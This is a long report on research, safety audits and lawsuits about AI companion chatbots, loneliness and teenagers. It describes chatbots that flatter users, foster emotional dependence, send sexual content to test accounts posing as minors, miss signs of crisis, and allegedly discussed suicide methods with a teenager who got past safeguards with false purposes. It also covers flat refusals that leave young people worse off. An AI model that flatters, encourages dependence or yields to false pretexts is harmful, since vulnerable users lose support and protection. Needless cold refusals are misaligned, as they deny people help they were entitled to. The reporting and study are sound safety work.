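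People also often claim that chatbots offer useful practice. A shy person could rehearse a difficult conversation with one, or get used to talking about feelings, and then find it easier with people. In the closest test of this idea, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health, loneliness or relationships afterwards. A large gain in social skill should have shown up at least partly in those measures, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. Participants also had no instructions to rehearse anything, so a trial of deliberate practice could turn out differently.

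Some participants did report that Replika had affected their dealings with other people. They tended to see it as more humanlike, and participants who saw it that way tended to be those who had most wanted company at the start. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern. But their main measure of impact counted only how far an answer was from "no effect", so someone who felt the chatbot had helped her marriage would get the same score as someone who felt it had done equal damage.

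### The case for harm: dependence and withdrawal

Critics of companions fear that people will come to need them, and that they will see less of other people as a result.

The British trial has the most direct evidence on dependence. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who became sadder about the week's conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, and found this pattern in 23%. Anyone's ratings drift a little over a month, so some people would fit this pattern by chance, and the 23% alone means little. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people given a warm chatbot than among those given a cold one. Among those who also talked about their feelings, which is closer to how people use a companion, the difference was about 9 points.

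The researchers call these figures a "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, but here harm means a change in how people answered a few questions. It didn't require neglecting a job or a friend. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, which seems more like fondness than addiction. That was about twice the rate among people who had talked to it only once.

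By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports that a follow-up four weeks after the Replika trial found the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. So using a companion for ten minutes a day doesn't make most people dependent on it. But researchers had picked these participants and paid them to take part, whereas someone who has spent a year building a persona has chosen it and has much more to lose.

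A recent experiment suggests that chatbots may change how people feel about their friends before affecting how often people see them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, which readily affirmed whatever they thought. Others had a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives, a challenging one that argued back, or no chatbot.

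By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. Users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

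Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points. Another possible explanation is that having a chatbot always take your side in a quarrel makes you think worse of the other person. The team tested this in an extra experiment with 1,099 people and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more.

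The effect is small and comes from flattery, not from chatbots in general. A provider could reduce it by making the chatbot agree less, but many users would dislike the change. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Warmth and flattery are also hard to separate in practice. In tests of the British team's model, increasing its relationship-seeking also made it much more sycophantic.

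### Loneliness first, or the companion first?

All these trials were short, and most relationships with companions last longer than a month. The only studies of longer periods are observational, following people who chose for themselves whether to use a companion.

The most detailed study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the US. Of these, 237 donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages. The paper first appeared as *The Rise of AI Companions* and is unrelated to the Elon University survey of that name.

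Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". In the donated chats, 68% of sessions included romantic or intimate roleplay, although some of this was surely just storytelling. A survey that asks people why they use a chatbot could therefore miss most of what they do with it.

Users who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who came for other reasons, particularly if they used the site intensively or confided in it a lot. Yet intensive use on its own was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want a chatbot companion, but having one did not seem to make up for the lack of friends.

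The study collected its data at one point in time, so its results have at least three possible explanations: unhappy people seek companions, companions make people unhappy, or both. Zhang and colleagues describe both causal directions. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, used only the second in its headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (2026).

A small invented model shows why a single survey can't settle this. Suppose loneliness (*L*) and companion use (*C*) are unrelated at first, and that each partly carries over to a second survey:

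*L*₂ = 0.6 *L*₁ + *b* *C*₁ + chance

*C*₂ = 0.6 *C*₁ + *d* *L*₁ + chance

Here *b* is the effect of the companion on later loneliness, and *d* is the effect of loneliness on later companion use. If both are measured in standard deviations, their correlation in the second survey is 0.6 × (*b* + *d*). The survey reveals the sum of the two effects and nothing about how it divides:

| What is really happening | *d* | *b* | Correlation in the second survey |
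|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people seek companions | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Companions make people lonelier | 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

Researchers can estimate *b* and *d* separately when they have answers from the same people at both times. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this with adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys over a year, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

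People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. But both findings depend on a single question about isolation. With a broader and steadier measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected.

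The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the pattern a "spiral", because other things in people's lives could be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The researchers asked about breakups, moves and new babies, but they would have missed a slow falling-out with a friend. Folk still suspects that chatbots are something like "social junk food".

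The Character.AI researchers also surveyed their participants again after an average of 12 months, and 439 of the 1,182 responded (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026). How people had used the site at the start did not directly predict their later well-being, but there was an indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, heavy users at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people in person had lower well-being.

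The last two steps were measured in the same survey, so it can't show which came first. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and open Character.AI more often. The link is also tiny. Multiplying its two parts, −0.17 and about 0.14, gives roughly −0.02, so a person whose use was one standard deviation above average would score about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower on well-being by this route. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return. If people whose lives had gone especially well or badly were less likely to answer, the true link could be larger or smaller.

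Researchers could separate these explanations better with a longer trial that offers a companion to lonely people who want one, giving half of them access now and half in six months. Measuring loneliness and time spent with others throughout would show the effect of starting a relationship with a chatbot. Asking randomly chosen users to give up their existing companions would be harder to justify after the grief that followed the loss of GPT-4o. It would also make the harm of having a companion hard to distinguish from the pain of losing one.

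### What experiments can and can't show about teenagers

Teenagers are largely missing from this research, and the main experiment on them measures their preferences rather than how chatbots affect them. In *I am here for you* (2025), researchers showed young adolescents and their parents two versions of a conversation in which a chatbot helped with an everyday problem with other children. The versions were matched except that the chatbot wrote like a friend in one and was open about being a machine in the other.

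The adolescents favoured the friend-like version more than their parents did. They found it more likable, more trustworthy and emotionally closer than the plain version, but judged the two equally helpful. The friend-like style especially appealed to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Boys trusted it more and felt closer to it than girls did. Parents who preferred the plain version often wanted children reminded that AI has no real feelings, though many parents were happy for their own child to have the friendly one.

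Because both styles seemed equally helpful, rules like those in ChatGPT's teen mode, which forbid it to imply that it has feelings, might do little to reduce its value as a source of advice. But a plainer chatbot would appeal less to the teenagers such rules are most meant to protect, and some of them might look for a warmer one elsewhere. Reading a conversation is also different from having one. The British adults came to like the cold chatbots more over a month, but nobody has tested whether 13-year-olds would.

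Researchers can never run a direct experiment on how erotic roleplay affects minors, because assigning children to it would expose them to the harm the trial was meant to measure. Neither the child's agreement nor a parent's signature would make that acceptable. In the British trial, adults gave informed consent, could stop any conversation and report harm, and received advice about relationships with AI at the end. Those protections are reasonable for an adult who might miss a chatbot, but they would not justify involving a child in a sexual exchange.

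Researchers can still run trials of protective changes, for example by giving some teenagers a plainer chatbot than the one they already use. They can also follow teenagers who have already had such exchanges, as long as they offer help to those who need it. A provider could compare users just before and just after their eighteenth birthday, when the stricter mode ends. Because the two groups would be nearly the same age, a sudden difference in well-being would probably be due to the rules or to other changes that come with turning 18. The comparison would leave out everyone who had given a false birth date, and researchers would learn little from it about 13-year-olds.

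## What chatbots do when the user appears to be a child: tests and audits

Because it would be unethical to ask children to start sexual conversations with chatbots, journalists, campaigners and researchers have tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI by posing as minors. They got explicit sexual replies from ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots in early 2025, and from Grok in tests that ended in January 2026. By October 2026, ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay on teenagers' accounts, but it still wrote to testers like a friend and often failed to direct a teenager in crisis to help.

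### How testers pose as minors

A tester usually opens an account with a teenager's birth date, sends prepared messages or chats freely in character, and scores the replies against a list of things the chatbot should and shouldn't do. Some testers give an adult's birth date instead, to see whether the product detects that the user is a child.

Common Sense Media now runs its tests through its Youth AI Safety Institute. According to the institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, staff play a range of teenagers, from curious to vulnerable to provocative. They draw on expert advice, existing tests and real conversations between children, and often send the same message several times because a chatbot's replies can vary. The institute shows its findings to the company behind the chatbot before publication and considers factual corrections, but doesn't let the company edit the report.

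Such a test can show that a failure is possible, but not how many children encounter it, because testers choose messages that are likely to expose a fault. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages from teenagers comes from someone in crisis, and a chatbot mishandles a quarter of those. It then mishandles one in 4,000 of all teenagers' messages in this way, but a test made up entirely of crisis messages would produce a failure rate of 25%. The 25% figure matters more to a teenager in crisis, while the lower figure is closer to what most families would notice.

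A test that finds no failures can also miss a real risk. If a chatbot refuses all 300 of the testers' requests for sexual roleplay, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a chatbot with that rate has a one-in-twenty chance of refusing all 300. At that rate, a teenager who asked for sexual roleplay in one conversation a week would have a 41% chance of at least one failure within a year.

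Testers are adults and may not write like 13-year-olds. Most of their accounts are new, so they lack the stored memories and private jokes that build up over months with a companion. The product they tested may change within weeks, often in response to the test.

### The press tests of April 2025

The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months. The tests began in January 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Both Meta AI, the company's official assistant, and user-made characters had sexual conversations with testers posing as minors, and sometimes escalated them. Some did so in the voices of celebrities, though Meta had assured those celebrities that their voices would not be used this way.

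Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors* reported Meta's objection that the tests were "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection is fair about frequency, because the newspaper's test could not measure how often chatbots have sexual conversations with minors. But Meta also stopped Meta AI from engaging in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors. The company already had the ages it used for this change, so it could have made it before the newspaper raised the issue.

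Two days after the Journal published its investigation, TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a 'bug' that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had generated graphic erotica for accounts registered to users under 18 and had sometimes encouraged the tester to ask for something more explicit. This is the clearest of the early cases because OpenAI confirmed the finding. The company said its rules already forbade such replies to minors and began deploying a fix.

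In September 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would train ChatGPT to stop flirting with users under 18 (Brandom, 2025, *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*). Meta also said that year that it would update its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors (*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*).

Tests also found problems unrelated to sex. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then supplied the harmful detail anyway.

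### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after its launch

The most thorough test of a single product is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, 2026. Its testers ran a full set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT's teen mode on August 18, they checked that their accounts had it and sent the same prompts again. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

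This design is much better than a single round of testing because the same messages went to the same kinds of account in each round. It still can't separate the effect of the teen mode from the effects of other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT that summer. OpenAI introduced the mode gradually, so a stronger test would have compared accounts that had it with accounts that didn't have it yet, on the same day.

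**Sexual and romantic roleplay.** ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that it also refused to enter a romantic relationship. This is a large improvement over the erotica of April 2025. Fried (2026) is slightly more cautious in *Not safe for kids*, writing that ChatGPT "generally" did not provide sexual or romantic roleplay.

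**Talking like a friend.** OpenAI's head of youth and families had told NPR that the model should not be "the friend of a teen". But when a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Fowler (2026), writing from inside the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says the answers about friendship were no better after the launch than before. The new mode had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep a conversation going, but it still invited users to stay in other ways, even in conversations about a crisis (Bot Mutiny, *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk*, 2026).

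ChatGPT doesn't claim any feelings in the reply about friends, so it could follow one part of its rules and still discourage a teenager from cutting back. OpenAI also lets teenagers choose a friendlier style and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out in August. The company says these settings make the product personal without "blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship". In the British trial of a chatbot with adjustable warmth, moderate warmth was enough to make adults more attached, so a ban on romance leaves much of what draws people to a companion.

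**Help in a crisis.** After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the cases where the institute thought it should have referred the teenager to crisis help. Fowler reports that, for prompts the institute's clinical reviewers had flagged as needing such help, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% after. It recommended a specific kind of medical or mental health professional in 68% before and 58% after. But it more often urged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance.

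With about 180 scored replies in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a drop of ten points. OpenAI responded that its larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both findings could be true, because the institute measured the share of replies to a fixed set of prompts, while the number of hotline messages across ChatGPT could rise just because more teenagers brought up suicide or self-harm.

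**Alerts to parents.** Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. None of the parent accounts received an alert. The wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

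OpenAI's objection is strongest for the alert tests. It says that linking two accounts takes several hours, and that most of the institute's alert tests may have finished before then. The four alerts came from accounts with weeks of history, which had finished linking, so they fit OpenAI's explanation as well as the institute's. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alert. Those accounts are the best evidence of a fault in the alerts. The other accounts show that parents who set up the controls on the evening they become worried may get no alerts that night. According to Fowler, OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests.

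**Children registered as adults.** Testers also opened accounts with adult birth dates and, over a week, sent roughly 1,000 prompts suggesting they were much younger. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote several times that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took the stated age into account, but the accounts never switched to teen mode.

OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction deliberately uses several signals instead of just accepting a user's stated age, and can take up to two weeks. It says users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in teen mode. The testers stopped after seven days, so they can't tell whether the accounts would have switched to teen mode in the second week. OpenAI's caution makes some sense, because adults also type "I'm 13" in jokes and stories. But the company could apply the stricter rules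 at once and lift them if the other signals pointed to an adult, which would protect a real 13-year-old from the first day.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it improves. It based the rating on ChatGPT's worst failures, not its average performance. The institute expects a chatbot to catch at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and ChatGPT fell below the institute's threshold on three of the five kinds of severe harm tested. OpenAI seems to have largely stopped ChatGPT from producing erotica for children, though a parent who reads only the rating might not realize this. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, told Harrison Dupré that the new mode didn't behave very differently from the old ChatGPT in warning parents, acting like a friend or helping with schoolwork.

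The institute takes money from philanthropists and technology companies, including some whose products it rates. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI funds Common Sense Media, and OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* says the OpenAI Foundation supports the institute. The institute says it has complete editorial independence, and the rating doesn't look like a favour to a funder. But Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's safety, which gives it a reason to publicise failures. The institute's before-and-after percentages deserve more weight than the label.

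### Grok, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 using accounts for ages 13 to 17, some with true ages and some with false ones. Users who gave an age under 18 in the app could use only the default chat, a voice mode for stories and trivia, and a red panda companion called Good Rudi.

In long conversations on teenagers' accounts, Grok's panda, which was suitable for children at first, began to reply in the voices of Grok's adult companions and let testers reach sexual content and erotic roleplay meant for adults. The testers did not use sophisticated jailbreaks, which they considered beyond most teenagers. The panda would probably have been rated better in a test of only five messages.

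Grok's adult companions also sent notifications inviting users to continue a sexual scene. Users could raise their "relationship level" by talking more, and unlock clothing for the character by keeping up daily streaks. A teenager who gave a false age got all of this. Grok and ChatGPT have the same overall rating, Grok because it offered explicit material and rewarded users for coming back, and ChatGPT because it handled crises badly, though it refused explicit roleplay.

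The ratings of other chatbots have also become harsher since August 2024, when Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reported two early ratings. The newer ratings in the table come from the separate assessments and from the list on Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page.

| Chatbot | Earlier rating | More recent rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | High risk (ChatGPT 5) | Unacceptable, October 2026 |
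| Claude | Minimal risk, August 2024 | Moderate, March 2026 |
| Gemini for teenagers | Low risk, August 2024 | High |
| Grok | None listed | Unacceptable, January 2026 |
| Meta AI | None listed | Unacceptable |

Both the products and the tests have changed, so the chatbots did not necessarily get worse. The tests now cover relationships and crises as well as prohibited content. Researchers would have to run the 2024 tests on today's models to separate the effect of the product changes from the effect of the new tests.

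Claude has the mildest rating of the five, but its terms exclude anyone under 18. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Claude notes that users report their own age, so a minor can still get in by giving a false age. The organization's *Claude* page advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford Medicine laboratory reported on how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI responded to teenagers with mental health problems. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but consistently failed to recognise other conditions. In a separate assessment of Meta AI, Common Sense Media found that the chatbot engaged with harmful ideas and sometimes answered a request for healthy support with only an apology. It also remembered earlier conversations, which can make a companion seem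 attentive, but it kept bringing up the most worrying details, such as extreme weight-loss goals.

### Longer conversations with simulated teenagers

An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT also became less safe in long conversations. Human testers can hold only a limited number of long conversations, so in *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play the teenager.

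Twelve clinicians helped write 106 scenarios, each with a teenager's age, history, sources of support and reason for opening the chatbot. The simulated teenager, writing in short, casual texts, then exchanged up to 20 messages with each of 18 chatbots. When a chatbot suggested outside help or set a limit, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. Another model scored the 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

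Each chatbot took the test with and without instructions based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. The instructions included the user's age, given as 13 to 17, and rules such as avoiding romantic roleplay and emotional dependence.

| Type of failure | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria combined | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
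| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The first column roughly shows how a chatbot might respond to a child it takes for an adult, and the second how it might respond once it knows her age. Knowing her age seems to make a big difference for romance and sex. But the instructions also described the desired behaviour, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the age alone. The instructions made no difference when the chatbot had to notice a risk that the teenager only hinted at.

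With the instructions, the failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but many replies improved only to "partly met", a category that grew from 42% to 67%. The share that fully met the standard rose from about 4% to only 18%.

Mock and colleagues also count a criterion as failed if the chatbot fails it in any of about nine versions of a scenario, so an overall failure rate of 43% doesn't mean that the chatbot fails in 43% of conversations. If a chatbot had a 6% chance of failing in each of nine versions, independently, it would fail at least one of them 43% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real versions share much of their text. In the direct comparisons, failure rates without the instructions were 19.9% for teenagers who accepted help and 23.7% for those who declined it.

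Declining help had a much larger effect on the emotional dependence criterion. Without the instructions, failures rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager turned down support from other people. With them, failures rose by only 1.6 points. Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning text they generated before replying, and this text suggests a cause. When it identified a risk but the chatbot skipped a necessary step, the reason given was almost always that the teenager had refused that step. A chatbot trained to respect users' wishes can become the only one a lonely teenager talks to, even if it never suggests avoiding other people.

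Chatbots also failed more often when the simulated teenager objected to a limit. Without the instructions, these objections raised failures on emotional dependence by 8.8 points and on diagnosing a mental health condition by 11.8 points. The objections were ordinary arguing, which requires no technical knowledge.

With the instructions, failure rates varied widely between models, from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at its highest effort setting, to 43.6% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Common Sense Media, which rated Meta AI "unacceptable", tested the product that a teenager would open. Mock and colleagues connected directly to the models, without the apps' own memory, alerts and age checks, so a model could do well in their test even if the app built on it was badly designed.

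The scoring is only moderately reliable. Ten clinicians checked 30 conversations. The scoring model matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of the points where they had one, but most of those points concerned whether a criterion applied. For the 58 replies scored on how well the chatbot did, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic. Twenty exchanges are also too few to show whether the limits on romance hold over a relationship of several months.

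### When a refusal leaves a child worse off

Most tests count a refusal as a success. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, whether they agreed. Each read two or three invented messages from a young person, with two real chatbot replies to each, and judged whether the replies would leave the young person better or worse off.

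One message came from a 14-year-old who wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One reply helped with the gift, and the practitioners were alarmed that it treated the relationship as normal. They preferred a reply that pointed out the age difference and said it was a concern. Filters for sexual content and refusal tests would miss this kind of failure because the dangerous person is outside the conversation.

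Several practitioners thought a flat refusal could do harm. One said that a child who has always felt alone and finally asks for support may take a refusal as proof that asking is useless. One practitioner thought that a girl who doesn't see her relationship as abusive would never call a hotline with "sexual assault" in its name, even if it was the right referral. Counting hotline referrals, as the institute partly did with ChatGPT, therefore measures whether the chatbot offered help but not whether a teenager would use it.

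Cha and colleagues make four criticisms of existing benchmarks, the standard sets of prompts used to compare models:

- Adults or language models write many of the prompts, which don't sound like children.
- Some prompts test dangers that general safety tests already cover, with little that is specific to childhood.
- Some treat reasonable questions as forbidden, such as what happens if someone drinks too much at a party.
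- A refusal usually earns full marks, whatever happens to the child next.

The practitioners were predicting how children would react, and nobody checked those predictions with children. They also disagreed, for example over how specific a chatbot's advice should be. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the replies came from models that companies have since replaced, and each example showed only one message and one reply. SAFE-Teen addresses several of the criticisms by using clinicians' scenarios, longer conversations and criteria that penalise chatbots for failing to offer support. Only two of the six earlier evaluations in its comparison scored a whole conversation.

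Refusing is still the right response when a 14-year-old asks for sexual roleplay. The practitioners were concerned with what else the chatbot says when it refuses. One wanted chatbots to say clearly that they are only a tool, but warned that a harsh version, such as "I'm not your friend, go away", could make a young person more anxious. Adults in companion forums complained of similar coldness when ChatGPT turned them away.

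The wider research has the same gap. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most of the risks they found, researchers had only proposed a safeguard. Few had built one, and fewer had tested one. The tests often measured technical accuracy rather than whether children were safer.

### How many of the failures needed a bypass

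The table sorts the main failures by how a child would encounter them. "Known minor" means that the user's age was available to the chatbot or recorded in the account.

| Test | What went wrong | How the child would encounter it | Bypass needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Sexual roleplay | Known minor | Disputed: Meta called the tests contrived |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Graphic erotica | Known minor | None reported |
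| Grok's panda, 2025–26 | Drifted into sexual content | Known minor | No sophisticated jailbreak |
| Grok's adult companions, 2025–26 | Erotic roleplay | Treated as an adult | False age in the app; the website did not check |
| ChatGPT's teen mode, 2026 | Friend-like talk, missed referrals, missing alerts | Known minor | None |
| ChatGPT accounts with adult birth dates, 2026 | No switch to the teen mode within a week | Treated as an adult | False birth date |
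| SAFE-Teen with instructions, 2026 | Romantic or sexual boundary crossed in 5% of cases | Known minor | None, though some simulated teenagers argued |

None of the seven rows depends on a documented jailbreak. Two involve a false age, and Meta disputes another. In most of the rest, a teenager could have encountered the failure through ordinary use of the product.

These tests can't establish that teenagers rarely use jailbreaks, because Common Sense Media left sophisticated ones out of its Grok tests and Cha and colleagues excluded young people who were trying to break the rules. Test accounts also can't show how many teenagers respond to a refusal by moving to a less restricted service.

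## Individual cases, lawsuits and internal company documents

Unlike test accounts, lawsuits can sometimes show what happens to a real teenager who confides in a chatbot night after night, because families recover the actual conversations and courts can order companies to hand over internal messages. But most of what the public knows about these cases comes from people trying to win them.

An allegation is what one side says happened, usually in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. An admission is something a party concedes against its own interest. A finding is what a judge or jury decides after weighing the evidence. When a judge decides early on to let a lawsuit go ahead, the judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. News reports sometimes wrongly treat these early rulings as findings. No court has found that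 a chatbot caused a death in any of the cases described here.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

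The complaint describes ChatGPT as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. It accuses the chatbot of "cultivating a relationship with Adam" while drawing him away from the people who could have supported him, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. His parents say ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, offered to help him write a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company did nothing about them.

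According to TIME (2025), the family amended the complaint in October 2025 to allege that, in the months before Adam's death, OpenAI relaxed safeguards that would have stopped ChatGPT from engaging in conversations about self-harm. The family now accuses the company of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. This could raise the damages, but the family's lawyers must prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them, which is harder than proving carelessness.

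OpenAI answered in November. Its filing called the death devastating but "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company made several arguments:

- ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He had told it that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it.
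- He had also told it that he had reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him.
- He had broken the terms of use, and had got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, including that they concerned a fictional character.

The last argument is OpenAI's "misuse" defence, which Booth (2025) reported in the Guardian. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

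The two sides are largely arguing about the same chat history. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selected passages that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI's own figure of a hundred referrals also needs context, because it could mean that ChatGPT urged Adam to get help whenever he mentioned suicide, or that it attached a hotline number to replies that otherwise went along with him.

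In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with 11 other ChatGPT cases so that one judge could manage them, and paused them all until that judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers by August. As of early December, the court appears not to have set a trial date or ruled on the misuse defence.

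### Who is responsible when a teenager gets past a safeguard?

OpenAI's defence is partly convincing. Novelists, teachers and worried friends also ask about suicide, and a chatbot can't tell who is typing. Refusing everyone would fail many people with good reasons to ask, but accepting the reasons people give would let some users get answers by lying. A company seems less to blame if it warned a user many times and the user then deceived it than if it gave no warning.

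But manufacturers have to plan for how people will actually use a product. Safety rules for swimming pools, for example, specify how high the fence must be because children climb fences. California's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a full defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is hard to argue that a teenager making up an excuse meets that test.

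A British case looks similar. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a 16-year-old from Hampshire who also got past ChatGPT's safeguards by giving a false purpose. If two teenagers in different countries did this independently, it probably takes no special skill. But the Raine court will care about what OpenAI could foresee before April 2025, so the company's own test results from that period would be much better evidence than a case that came to light afterwards.

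Adam's age weakens the defence further, because courts generally judge a child's carelessness against a reasonably careful child of the same age, not an adult. His parents also had fewer ways to step in than parents have now, because OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after his death.

Giving ChatGPT a false reason to bypass its safeguards may explain why it discussed methods, but not why it encouraged a boy to confide in it instead of his mother, as the complaint alleges. The plaintiffs who asked for the cases to be grouped blame "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details", along with human-like mannerisms, flattery and round-the-clock availability. Adults with chatbot companions praise several of the same features.

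The hundred referrals also support both sides' arguments. They show that a safeguard kept working, but they also suggest that the software kept detecting danger while the conversation continued. A librarian who had referred a boy to a crisis line fifty times would be unlikely to still believe that he was researching a novel.

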